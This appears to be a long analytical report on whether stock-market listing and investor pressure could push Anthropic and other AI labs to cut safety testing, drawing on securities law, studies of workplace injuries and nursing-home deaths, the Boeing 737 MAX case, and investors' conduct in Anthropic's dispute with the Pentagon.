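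Google's handling of a software flaw is the closest precedent for a hidden safety problem. In March 2018 its staff found that a bug in Google+, its social network, had exposed users' private data. Google fixed the bug without disclosing it, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in quarterly filings that its risks had not materially changed. After the Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, shareholders sued. A federal appeals court let the main claims proceed in 2021, because a warning that something could happen may mislead investors if it already has. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million.

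A lab that hides a dangerous test result could face the same kind of claim. That threat gives it a good reason to disclose problems but a much weaker one to spend time fixing them, because a $350 million payment is about 1.5% of the estimated $23 billion that a six-week delay costs Anthropic's shareholders. The money also goes to investors, not to people the product harmed. Fear of lawsuits might also discourage staff from writing down their doubts, though nobody has measured this at an AI lab.

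### What Anthropic's prospectus tells investors about safety

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which also develops AI, covered its risks in 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

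Anthropic tells investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will restrict the right capabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it may find dangerous abilities only after release and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Shareholders therefore know that Anthropic might hold back or withdraw a product, but Anthropic gives them no rule for when it would.

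Investors in a listed lab can see why it would be reluctant to pause releases. In *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) reviewed a draft filing in which Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue. If that pattern holds, a lab that released nothing for six months would depend on products that usually supply less than a fifth of its sales.

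Anthropic also warns that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of companies without such limits, Yeni Şafak reports. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi concludes that the company will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. He also thinks Anthropic plays down how much it would give up for safety in order to look more like a normal company. If he is right, the wish to reassure investors affected what Anthropic wrote about safety before its shares went on sale, though not necessarily what it does.

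In the draft, Anthropic wrote that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, but also that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. Amodei sounded more confident when he told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can understand and control, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Both statements could be true, because customers may well pay for a model that follows instructions and doesn't tamper with their files, but they have less reason to pay for tests that protect other people from biological weapons.

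The Los Angeles Times columnist counted 42 uses of "Company Purpose", Anthropic's term for developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, in the first public version of the prospectus. Anthropic says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve this purpose. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic also lists drift from its mission under competitive pressure as a risk, because drift could damage the culture to which it attributes its success. The purpose of a prospectus is to warn people who might lose money, so even the loss of the company's purpose is presented there as a threat to the business.

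The passage on insurance comes closest to the argument about limited liability. Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Investors can read this as a risk to their shares, but most of the uninsured loss would fall on other people.

### The founders' promises and the legal wording

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He mentioned no exception for competitors. In its prospectus, Anthropic gives no assurance that its safeguards will work and stresses how much it depends on frequent releases.

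A company can refuse to release a model it considers unsafe and still decline to slow down alone once it considers the model safe enough. But Amodei did not say how much confidence is necessary or who decides. An earlier pledge, described in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* in 2024, was easier to check. Anthropic promised not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards for them.

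Securities law gives a listed company a reason to make vague claims about safety rather than specific ones. Courts usually treat a statement such as "we are obsessed with safety" as too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. But investors can sue over a specific claim, such as that the company tested every model for eight weeks, if it was false when made.

Risk factors protect a company in a similar way. Once Anthropic has warned that safety measures may slow it down, a shareholder who loses money on a delay will struggle to claim they weren't warned. The same holds for losses caused by failed safeguards. A 1995 law strengthens this defence for forecasts made after the IPO, if the company gives meaningful warnings alongside them. The law doesn't cover statements made in the IPO itself, so companies rely there on an older court doctrine with much the same effect. Warnings do not excuse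 a false statement about the present, as Alphabet found.

The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus leave it free to delay or release a model. They describe what might happen to an investor's money and contain no promise that a court could enforce. The company's duty to balance public benefit against profit comes from its charter and Delaware law, and would be the same if the prospectus had not mentioned extinction. ABC News compares this with Google, which put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus without being legally bound by it.

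### Research on listing and short-termism

Short-termism means giving up long-run value to improve near-term results. The best-known evidence that listed companies do this comes from their own executives. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 American financial executives and interviewed 20 more. Of those surveyed, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance if their company looked likely to miss its quarterly earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project in that situation, even at a small cost to the company's value. Separately, 78% said they would give up some value to keep earnings smooth, though most would give up only a little.

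Safety testing resembles the spending these executives would cut, because its cost is immediate and nobody can point to the accident it prevented. But their answers are about hypothetical situations, and about earnings rather than revenue growth, which matters most to investors in AI labs.

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared American companies that completed an IPO with others that filed for one and then withdrew. A company might withdraw because its prospects have worsened, which would bias the comparison, so he used movements of the Nasdaq index in the two months after filing. A falling market makes companies more likely to withdraw but should have little direct effect on the quality of their inventions years later. He found that going public reduced the average number of citations per patent, a measure of an invention's importance, by about 40%, but did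 not reduce the number of patents. Skilled inventors left, those who stayed produced less important work, and the companies hired new inventors and bought inventions from outside.

The departures may be the most relevant part for Anthropic, whose staff became rich enough to leave. If its best safety researchers left, its safety work could suffer even without pressure from shareholders.

In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested about 6.8% of their assets a year and the listed ones about 3.7%. Listed companies also responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. This pattern supports short-termism over other explanations, but matching on size and industry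 cannot remove every difference between the two groups. The study also measured mainly physical investment, which is very different from model testing.

Feldman, Kawano, Patel and colleagues (2021) found nearly the opposite in corporate tax returns. *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* reports that listed companies invest more than comparable private ones, particularly in research, and that companies shift investment towards research after an IPO. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, Kaplan (2018) disputes the charge of short-termism itself, which critics have made against American companies since around 1980. If companies had been passing up good investments all that time, Kaplan argues, their profits should have suffered by now, but they were close to record levels. He adds that investors pay high prices for young companies whose profits are far in the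 future.

Anthropic fits Kaplan's last point well. Goldman Sachs doesn't expect it to have positive annual free cash flow (cash left after running costs and investment) until 2030, yet investors valued it at more than a trillion dollars. They are evidently willing to wait for profit, but seem less willing to wait for growth. Yeni Şafak reports that the expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion by late October, and that slower quarterly growth lowered expectations, although technology shares in general were also weak that autumn.

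Kaplan's argument also leaves out much of the safety question, because he asks whether companies neglect investments that would pay off for their owners. A delay that mainly protects outsiders might never pay off for the owners, so even perfectly patient shareholders could oppose it.

### When the founders hold most of the votes

Shareholders could replace the managers of most companies in these studies. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote and that the company warns voting shareholders they may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. One of Bernstein's results suggests that this difference matters, because patent quality declined less at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove.

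The executives whom Graham and his co-authors surveyed cited credibility with investors and a higher share price more often than their own bonuses as reasons for meeting targets. A founder whom shareholders cannot outvote may still want to meet targets for those two reasons.

Meta is a useful test, because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of its votes. In October 2022, after its shares had lost more than half their value that year, the investor Brad Gerstner published an open letter. He asked Meta to cut its staff costs by at least 20% and to spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse, Zuckerberg's project for virtual worlds. Within weeks Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs, about 13% of the workforce. Meta's revenue was falling in 2022, so he might have cut jobs without the letter. But he did not give up the metaverse, the project he cared about most, and the division responsible for it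 lost $16.1 billion in 2023, up from $13.7 billion the year before.

Going by that example, Anthropic's founders could resist market pressure for as long as they consider a delay essential. A falling share price would be more likely to change their minds about extra testing that they thought only marginally useful. They would also have to consider their employees, whose unvested stock units are worth about $114 billion at $106.45 a share. A 10% fall would cost employees more than $11 billion, and Anthropic may have to grant more shares to keep people whom its rivals want to hire.

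## Evidence from other industries on financial pressure and safety

Studies of stock-market listing mostly measure investment, patents and profits, not harm to people. Researchers have measured both financial pressure and physical harm in factories, mines and nursing homes, where American authorities collect records of injuries and deaths. In most of these studies, harm rose with financial pressure. But one careful study found that workplaces became safer after buyouts by private equity firms, which are known for demanding high returns.

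### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tested whether workplaces become more dangerous when companies are short of money, using injury records from 2002 to 2009 for 25,380 American workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies. Their main test compared each workplace with itself in other years, allowing for trends in its industry and state. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies), its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries that caused at least a day of missed work rose by 6.5%. Later debt did not predict injuries, so injuries were probably not causing the debt.

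Bad management could still cause both cash shortages and injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw studied three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. These were a 2004 tax break on foreign profits, the credit squeeze of 2007–08, and swings in the oil price, which affected what oil producers could spend on their other businesses. Each time, injuries fell when companies had more cash or rose when they had less. A one-standard-deviation change in cash flow changed injuries by an estimated 8.4% to 11.9%.

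None of the three tests is conclusive alone. Injuries at the companies hit hardest by the credit squeeze were already following a different trend, and the oil test covers only 19 producers. The tax result loses statistical significance in one version that compares workplaces within the same industry. The case for a real effect is that three unrelated events produced results in the same direction.

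A company with plenty of cash can also neglect safety if stopping work is expensive. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that injuries and breaches of safety rules in American metal mines rose substantially when metal prices rose. Events that only gave the mines more cash reduced injuries. When prices rose, the higher cost of lost output outweighed the safety benefit of the extra cash.

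*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety gets worse for ordinary workers when a company breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors gain more control. Lenders gain little from higher profits, which can give them a reason to favour caution, but they also want their money back quickly when a borrower is in trouble.

### Companies that just meet profit forecasts

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury rates at companies that met analysts' profit forecasts exactly, or beat them by no more than two cents a share, with rates at other companies. Companies that just meet their forecasts are more likely than others to have strained to reach them. The sample had more than 35,000 yearly injury records from workplaces of 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences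 of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at companies that just met their forecasts and 3.69 at the others. After controlling for other differences, injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at the companies that just met their forecasts. The researchers' own summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), gives a figure of roughly 12%.

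These companies had more injuries when they got more output from each worker, and when they cut the part of their budgets that includes training and supervision. Companies do not report safety spending separately, so nobody can be sure that these companies cut it.

The main problem with the comparison is that companies do not narrowly beat forecasts at random. A badly run company might both narrowly beat its forecasts and injure more people, which would lead the study to overstate the effect of pressure. The study could also understate the effect, because the comparison group includes companies that pushed their workers hard and still missed the forecast.

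The link between profit targets and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries and in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance. It was also weaker at companies with many government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. In each case, a company has more reason to think about injuries when trying to meet a profit target.

The risk extends beyond workers. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which American companies released 15% more toxins when they were close to their forecasts than when they were far above or below them. This result is closer to the worry about AI because pollution can harm people who neither work for the company nor buy from it.

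Attention from the stock market can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, and more discussion of safety when analysts attend a company's earnings calls. Perhaps analysts expose bad management over the long run, while their forecasts tempt managers to cut corners in a given quarter. In coal mining, however, Gilje and Wittry (2022) found in *Is Public Equity Deadly?* that mine safety deteriorated under publicly listed owners.

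### Deaths in nursing homes after buyouts

Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit some years later. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied what happened to patients when such firms bought American nursing homes. The data cover about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity firms bought 1,674. The 4.2 million patients were all on short stays paid for by Medicare, the public insurance for older people.

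After a private equity buyout, patients' chance of dying during their stay or in the 90 days after it rose by 0.3 percentage points relative to other nursing homes, or about 2% of the average. But the homes also took in healthier patients after a buyout, which would hide some of the harm. To account for this, Gupta and colleagues used how far patients lived from a private equity home. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, and how close they live to a private equity home appears to have little to do with how ill they are. By this method, going to a private equity home raised the chance of death by 11% of the average.

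The homes cut hours per patient by 3% for nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, but employed more registered nurses, who handle medical treatment. This change in staffing may be why patients with fewer illnesses suffered the larger relative increase in deaths. The homes also kept some patients longer, and Medicare pays in full only for the first 20 days of a stay.

Distance helps explain which patients went to which home, but not which homes the investors chose to buy. If they picked homes where care was about to get worse anyway, the estimate would be too high. Gupta and colleagues found no sign that care was declining before the purchases. They also cite earlier research on five chains in Ohio, which found little evidence of worse care but did not measure deaths.

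### Fewer injuries after buyouts of listed companies

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found the opposite for workers. Cohn and Wardlaw also wrote the study of debt. They and Nestoriak followed 395 workplaces of 114 listed companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. They compared each with up to five workplaces of similar size in the same industry. Over the four years after the buyout, injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% relative to the comparison group. The fall began in the second year, as one would expect if new working practices took time to have an effect.

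Better safety is a more likely explanation than worse record-keeping. The chance that officials found a serious violation in a surprise inspection fell by 22% to 29%. The companies also cut more jobs at their safer sites, so the improvement did not come simply from closing dangerous ones. Executives told the researchers that the new owners monitored operations more closely and concentrated on the main business. One former private equity executive said that owners sometimes planned for profits to fall for two years while they invested, which he thought a listed company could not do.

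Here too, investors do not choose companies at random, and they might have bought ones whose safety was about to improve. The 395 workplaces are also a small part of the 13,452 that the researchers first matched to the buyouts, mainly because the government surveys only some workplaces each year. But injury rates at the purchased and comparison workplaces had followed similar trends before the buyouts, which makes the result more credible.

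Injuries did not fall after buyouts of companies that were already private, although that sample was too small to rule out a change. Among listed companies, injuries fell most at those that many analysts had followed or whose shareholders traded often. Both patterns would make sense if private equity had freed managers from quarterly targets, but large, closely followed companies may also have had more to improve.

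### Why the same kind of owner had opposite effects

Debt explains part of the difference. Interest payments at the nursing homes rose by more than 200% after buyouts, and the decline in care was concentrated at homes with more financial liabilities. Injuries in Cohn and colleagues' sample also fell less where debt rose more, though the evidence for this is weak. But most buyouts add a lot of debt, so other changes at the listed companies must have more than offset the effect of the debt on injuries.

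A more important difference may be who pays for the harm. When a worker is injured, the employer loses production and pays more for insurance, and other workers may ask for higher pay to take the same risk. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury reduces a company's value by about $99,000, although they warn that the figure depends on many assumptions. A nursing home gets about three-quarters of its revenue from the government. Unless a death leads to a lawsuit or a penalty, the home may lose little more than the income from a bed that another patient soon fills.

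Workers also tend to know more than patients about the risks they face. They can often see that a machine is dangerous, and someone who later buys the company can examine its injury record. Cohn and colleagues found that private equity owners were more likely to take a company public when its injuries had fallen more. Patients and their families find it hard to judge care in advance, and Gupta and colleagues cite research showing that official quality ratings have little or no effect on which nursing home they choose. Gupta and colleagues also cite a study that found private equity owners increased nursing hours at homes with more local competition and reduced them at homes with less.

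Both industries are heavily regulated, so the amount of regulation cannot explain the results. Workplace rules impose fines for violations, and the insurance system makes injuries expensive. Medicare's payments, by contrast, rewarded nursing homes more directly for days of care than for keeping patients alive.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows in more detail how commercial pressure can affect particular safety decisions. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The majority staff of the US House transportation committee published a long investigation of Boeing's decisions in September 2020.

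The pressure on Boeing began when Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in 2010. American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered it in 2011. Boeing responded by updating the 737, as the 737 MAX, instead of designing a new aircraft. It promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. In its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing agreed to cut the price by at least $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training, or at least $150 million across Southwest's first order of 150 aircraft.

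The House investigators and the Justice Department documented several decisions that this promise, or the wish to save time and money, affected:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing kept a design that relied on one sensor, and assumed that airline pilots would respond within four seconds.
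- In 2013 employees noted that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.
- Boeing rejected a backup method of checking airspeed, partly because of its cost and the training it might require.
- In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) who decided on pilot training did not know this, and agreed to leave the system out of the pilots' manual.
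- In 2017 Boeing learned that an alert for disagreement between sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. It planned to fix the alert in 2020, and told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash.

Production schedules added to the pressure. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. In June 2018 a factory manager urged the head of the 737 programme to stop production because tired workers were making mistakes. Boeing, which was then raising output to 52 aircraft a month, did not stop production.

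The House investigators described "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing, but most of the pressure they documented came from Airbus, the airlines and the production schedule. No shareholder is known to have asked for a cheaper design. Boeing spent about $43 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, so it could have paid for a second sensor input and simulator training. Its case therefore looks more like that of the mines in a boom than that of an indebted factory. Indonesian investigators also listed contributing factors outside Boeing, including a wrongly calibrated sensor and the airline's maintenance.

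The crashes cost shareholders far more than the training would have. Boeing's shares fell 11% in the two trading days after the second crash, cutting the company's value by about $27 billion. American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion. A year later it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. The fine was $243.6 million, and most of the rest was compensation to airlines. Any further losses from March 2020 onward are hard to separate from those caused by the pandemic.

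Avoiding the $150 million price cut made financial sense only if doing so raised the chance of an $18.6 billion loss by less than about 0.8 percentage points. However, the promise of no new training was worth more than $150 million, because it also helped Boeing sell aircraft to other airlines. Not all shareholders lost money from the mistake. The share price reached a record of about $441 on 1 March 2019, four months after the first crash. Someone who bought at about $75 at the end of 2012 and sold that day received almost six times what they paid.

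### How AI labs compare

The studies and the Boeing case suggest six conditions that affect whether financial pressure harms safety. AI labs meet some of them much more clearly than others.

| Condition | Evidence from other industries | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cash reserves | Injuries rose when companies had less cash | Anthropic has large reserves; OpenAI is making heavy losses |
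| Cost of stopping | Injuries rose in mines when metal prices were high | Very high at both labs |
| Liability | The link with profit targets was weaker where injuries cost employers more | Customers can leave, but outsiders may be unable to collect damages |
| Visibility of defects | Families could not easily judge care, and pilots did not know about MCAS | Customers can test reliability, but not most dangerous abilities |
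| Regulation | Fines, insurance and lost contracts gave companies a reason to prevent injuries | No American regulator has to approve a model before release |
| Delay before harm | Boeing made its main design decisions years before the crashes | Anything from hours to years |

Anthropic's roughly $249 billion of cash can pay for almost any amount of testing. But its revenue grew by 47% in one quarter, so each week of delay now costs more than it did a few months ago. The study of mines suggests that the rising cost of delay can outweigh the effect of having ample cash. OpenAI faces the same cost of waiting from a weaker cash position, so it has more in common with both the mines and the indebted factories.

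Liability works reasonably well for ordinary failures. If a model deletes a business's files, the business can complain, sue or switch to a rival. But when someone uses a model to harm a stranger, the victim has no contract with the lab and may never learn which model was involved. Employers pay higher insurance premiums after injuries, but Anthropic warns that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident at all.

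Boeing had a simulator result that pointed to the failure that later killed people. A lab may discover a dangerous ability in a model only after release, as Anthropic tells its investors. Financial pressure at a lab could therefore do harm by cutting short the search for defects, even if nobody ignored a known defect. That harm would also be harder to prove, because there might be no test result like Boeing's.

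The FAA approved the 737 MAX partly because of checks by Boeing's own employees, so requiring official approval would not by itself protect a lab's decisions from commercial pressure. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, far less than the estimated $23 billion cost of a six-week delay at Anthropic. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general goes further, because a safety committee can stop a release.

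A lab can restrict a model on its own servers within hours, whereas Boeing needed 20 months to get its aircraft back into service. When harms build up slowly, a lab can therefore correct a hasty release much more easily than an aircraft maker can. That advantage disappears if someone has stolen the model, or if the first serious misuse is also the worst.

The effect sizes do not carry over to AI. About four in a hundred workers in these studies were injured each year, so a 10% change in that rate is detectable in a large sample. AI disasters that kill many people are too rare to calculate how much a revenue target adds to the risk. A lab could also reduce small failures because its customers notice them, while its risk of a large failure increases.

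Boeing and Anthropic also differ in who can remove the chief executive. Boeing's directors dismissed Dennis Muilenburg in December 2019, nine months after the second crash. Anthropic's outside shareholders could not force Amodei out, whether for being too slow or after an accident. Only the Long-Term Benefit Trust could bring about his removal over the founders' objections.

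## What investors have said and asked for

Outsiders know much less about what investors say to AI labs than Congress learned about Boeing, whose internal messages it could read because two aircraft had crashed. Most of what is known about investors comes from essays, podcasts and anonymous remarks to reporters. How much an investor's words or actions reveal depends partly on what the investor gives up. Praising safety in an interview takes no sacrifice, but an investor who phones a chief executive during a crisis to get a particular result uses up goodwill, and one who turns down an investment gives up a possible profit.

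By that standard, investors' strongest known intervention is still the effort to bring Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023, which was about who ran the company. Investors have said a lot about safety since then, but they have rarely attached consequences to what they said.

### Investors who oppose slowing down

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". His firm had reportedly bought OpenAI shares that April. In August 2025 it helped launch a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. The money was meant to influence elections and laws, not a particular lab. Andreessen Horowitz also owns shares in many start-ups that build on the labs' models, so it would have a financial reason to oppose strict regulation even if it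 owned no shares in a lab.

Vinod Khosla's venture firm invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019. Days after the board dismissed Altman, Khosla wrote in The Information that the directors had misapplied effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good, and could have delayed AI's benefits to the world. In a 2024 essay he accepted that AI has risks but argued that China was a far greater danger than an AI that turns on people.

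Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2025 that he wanted the company to become the leading provider of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within ten years. SoftBank committed about $60 billion of its own money to OpenAI across the 2025 and 2026 funding rounds. Son was not arguing against caution, but a long pause in AI development would make his goal harder to achieve.

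Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Five months later Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. An investor can evidently think a lab's warnings are wrong and still buy its shares, particularly if the lab also buys the investor's chips. Huang's view may also depend on how well the labs do. thezvi, in *AI #188*, summarises a podcast interview in which Huang treated safety as an engineering problem that he expected the labs to solve, but sounded like a "safety hawk" about what should happen if they couldn't. (The summary comes from a critic of Huang's, so he might put it differently.)

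None of these four is known to have asked a lab to shorten a test or bring a release forward. Their remarks are mostly about laws, rivals and the industry as a whole. The remarks could still affect labs indirectly, since a founder who wants Andreessen's money might take his manifesto into account when making decisions.

### Investors who ask for safeguards

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. His signature is better evidence of what an investor wants than most public statements, because a pause would probably have cost him money. No lab paused, which suggests that such requests can achieve little.

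Tallinn is an unusual investor because he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, and had worried about AI for years before Anthropic existed. After OpenAI's crisis that November, he told Semafor that the world should not rely on voluntary governance arrangements like OpenAI's to work as intended.

Some investors with more ordinary motives also see safety as good business. For *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, Mathews (2026) interviewed one who sat with Amodei at a fundraising dinner in 2023 and remembered that Amodei looked frightened when he talked about AI's risks. The investor believed that language models would never succeed unless people could trust them. That belief gives investors more reason to pay for reliability than for tests that protect people who don't use the models.

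Other requests have been more general. In November 2023 more than 30 venture firms, including General Catalyst, which later invested in Anthropic, backed voluntary commitments for start-ups. The start-ups were to forecast the risks of their products and test them, among other things, but faced no penalty for ignoring the commitments. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, published its expectations for companies the same year. It asked boards to take responsibility for AI, explain how their systems work and manage the risks, and it supported regulation. The fund resembles the diversified owner in Condon's argument because it has much to lose from harm to the wider economy. But a company could meet all of these requests and still release a model after a week of testing.

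Investors in popular labs also have a reason to say what the founders want to hear. In October 2024, OpenAI reportedly asked its new investors not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic. A company with that much leverage can also exclude an investor who complains about how it tests its models. Investors who publicly praise a founder's caution may therefore be doing little more than trying to secure a place in the next funding round.

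### Shareholder proposals at large technology companies

Shareholders of a listed company can put a request to a vote at its annual meeting. The result shows what many investors will support, though it usually doesn't bind the company.

In December 2023 about 21% of shareholder votes at Microsoft supported a proposal from the investment firm Arjuna Capital for an annual report on the risks of misinformation generated or spread with AI. A similar proposal at Meta got about 17% in May 2024. Mark Zuckerberg controlled around 61% of Meta's votes, so if he voted against it, more than two-fifths of the other votes were in favour. In December 2024 about 36% of votes at Microsoft supported a request from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, for a report on how the company obtains data to train AI.

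The higher vote for the data proposal fits the argument about limited liability, because improper use of data can lead to lawsuits against Microsoft, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on other people. This is weak evidence, though, because large funds often follow advisory firms' recommendations, which could explain the difference in votes.

All of these proposals asked for reports, not for a company to delay a model, test it for longer or accept lower revenue, so they are a poor measure of how much profit shareholders would give up for safety. Even so, Microsoft's shareholders voted by a large majority against a report that would have cost the company very little. Many of those votes came from funds that own the whole market, and in theory such funds should want more caution than other shareholders. These funds may have thought Microsoft already published enough, or they may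 have trusted its managers.

Shareholder proposals became a less reliable route after that. In November 2025 the staff of the US securities regulator announced that they would stop reviewing most companies' reasons for leaving proposals off the ballot in the coming season. The ownership rules at the time also required shareholders to have held at least $25,000 of voting stock for a year, or a smaller stake for longer, before submitting a proposal. If those rules still apply, people who first bought Anthropic shares at the IPO cannot submit a proposal until November 2027, and the founders could outvote them then.

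### Anthropic's investors and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use AI companies' models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" a day before the department's deadline of 27 February. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which he said would force all government contractors to stop using Claude.

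The contract was reportedly worth about $200 million, or 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue, but the label threatened much more revenue than that. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) put Anthropic's run rate at about $19 billion, with about 80% of it, or roughly $15 billion a year, coming from businesses. Losing a tenth of that business would have cost Anthropic more than seven times the value of the contract. Investors therefore had a strong reason to want the dispute settled, even if they had no opinion about autonomous weapons.

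Amodei discussed the matter with major investors and partners, including Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and discussed possible solutions with other investors. Some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration. Reuters, citing seven people familiar with the talks, reported that investors told Anthropic they still supported it but wanted a solution. Some were annoyed that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

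That complaint is about Amodei's manner, and no investor is known to have asked Anthropic to drop the two limits. A settlement might have required looser limits, but investors had some reason to hope it wouldn't, because OpenAI had just signed an agreement with the Pentagon that Altman said also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Other investors thought Amodei could not be seen to give in, because he would lose employees and the customers who had come to Anthropic for its stance. Even investors who cared only about the company's value could therefore disagree about whether holding firm would reduce it.

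Jassy was in an especially awkward position because Anthropic is the largest user of Amazon's own AI chips, and Amazon had supplied the cloud service through which Anthropic handled classified work. *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up in a meeting with Hegseth.

Smaller investors spoke more openly. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds told Mathews he respected Anthropic's positions, but said America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. He was also disappointed to see a matter of national security argued in public. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic overall, and thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't help.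 Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital published an essay in support.

Of these investors, Hable said most clearly that a safeguard is worth having even at a financial loss, but he was a small investor who did not expect such a loss. Mathews spoke to six people, one of whom had already sold, while roughly 270 holders owned shares alongside the largest backers. The interviews show that investors disagreed, but not how many were on each side or how much they owned.

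Formal support for Anthropic came mostly through other organisations. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, wrote a letter expressing concern about the label without naming Anthropic. It later joined TechNet and two other trade groups in a court brief about the effect on the technology sector and government contracting. Digital Watch's *Anthropic lawsuit gains Big Tech support in AI dispute* lists Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft among the companies that filed briefs, though some may have acted only through their trade groups. Gold's *Former judges side with Anthropic* lists Microsoft separately from the industry organisations. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) describes a separate brief from more than 30 employees of those two companies. An investor could support a brief against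 the label without approving of either limit, because any company that sells to the government would want protection from similar treatment.

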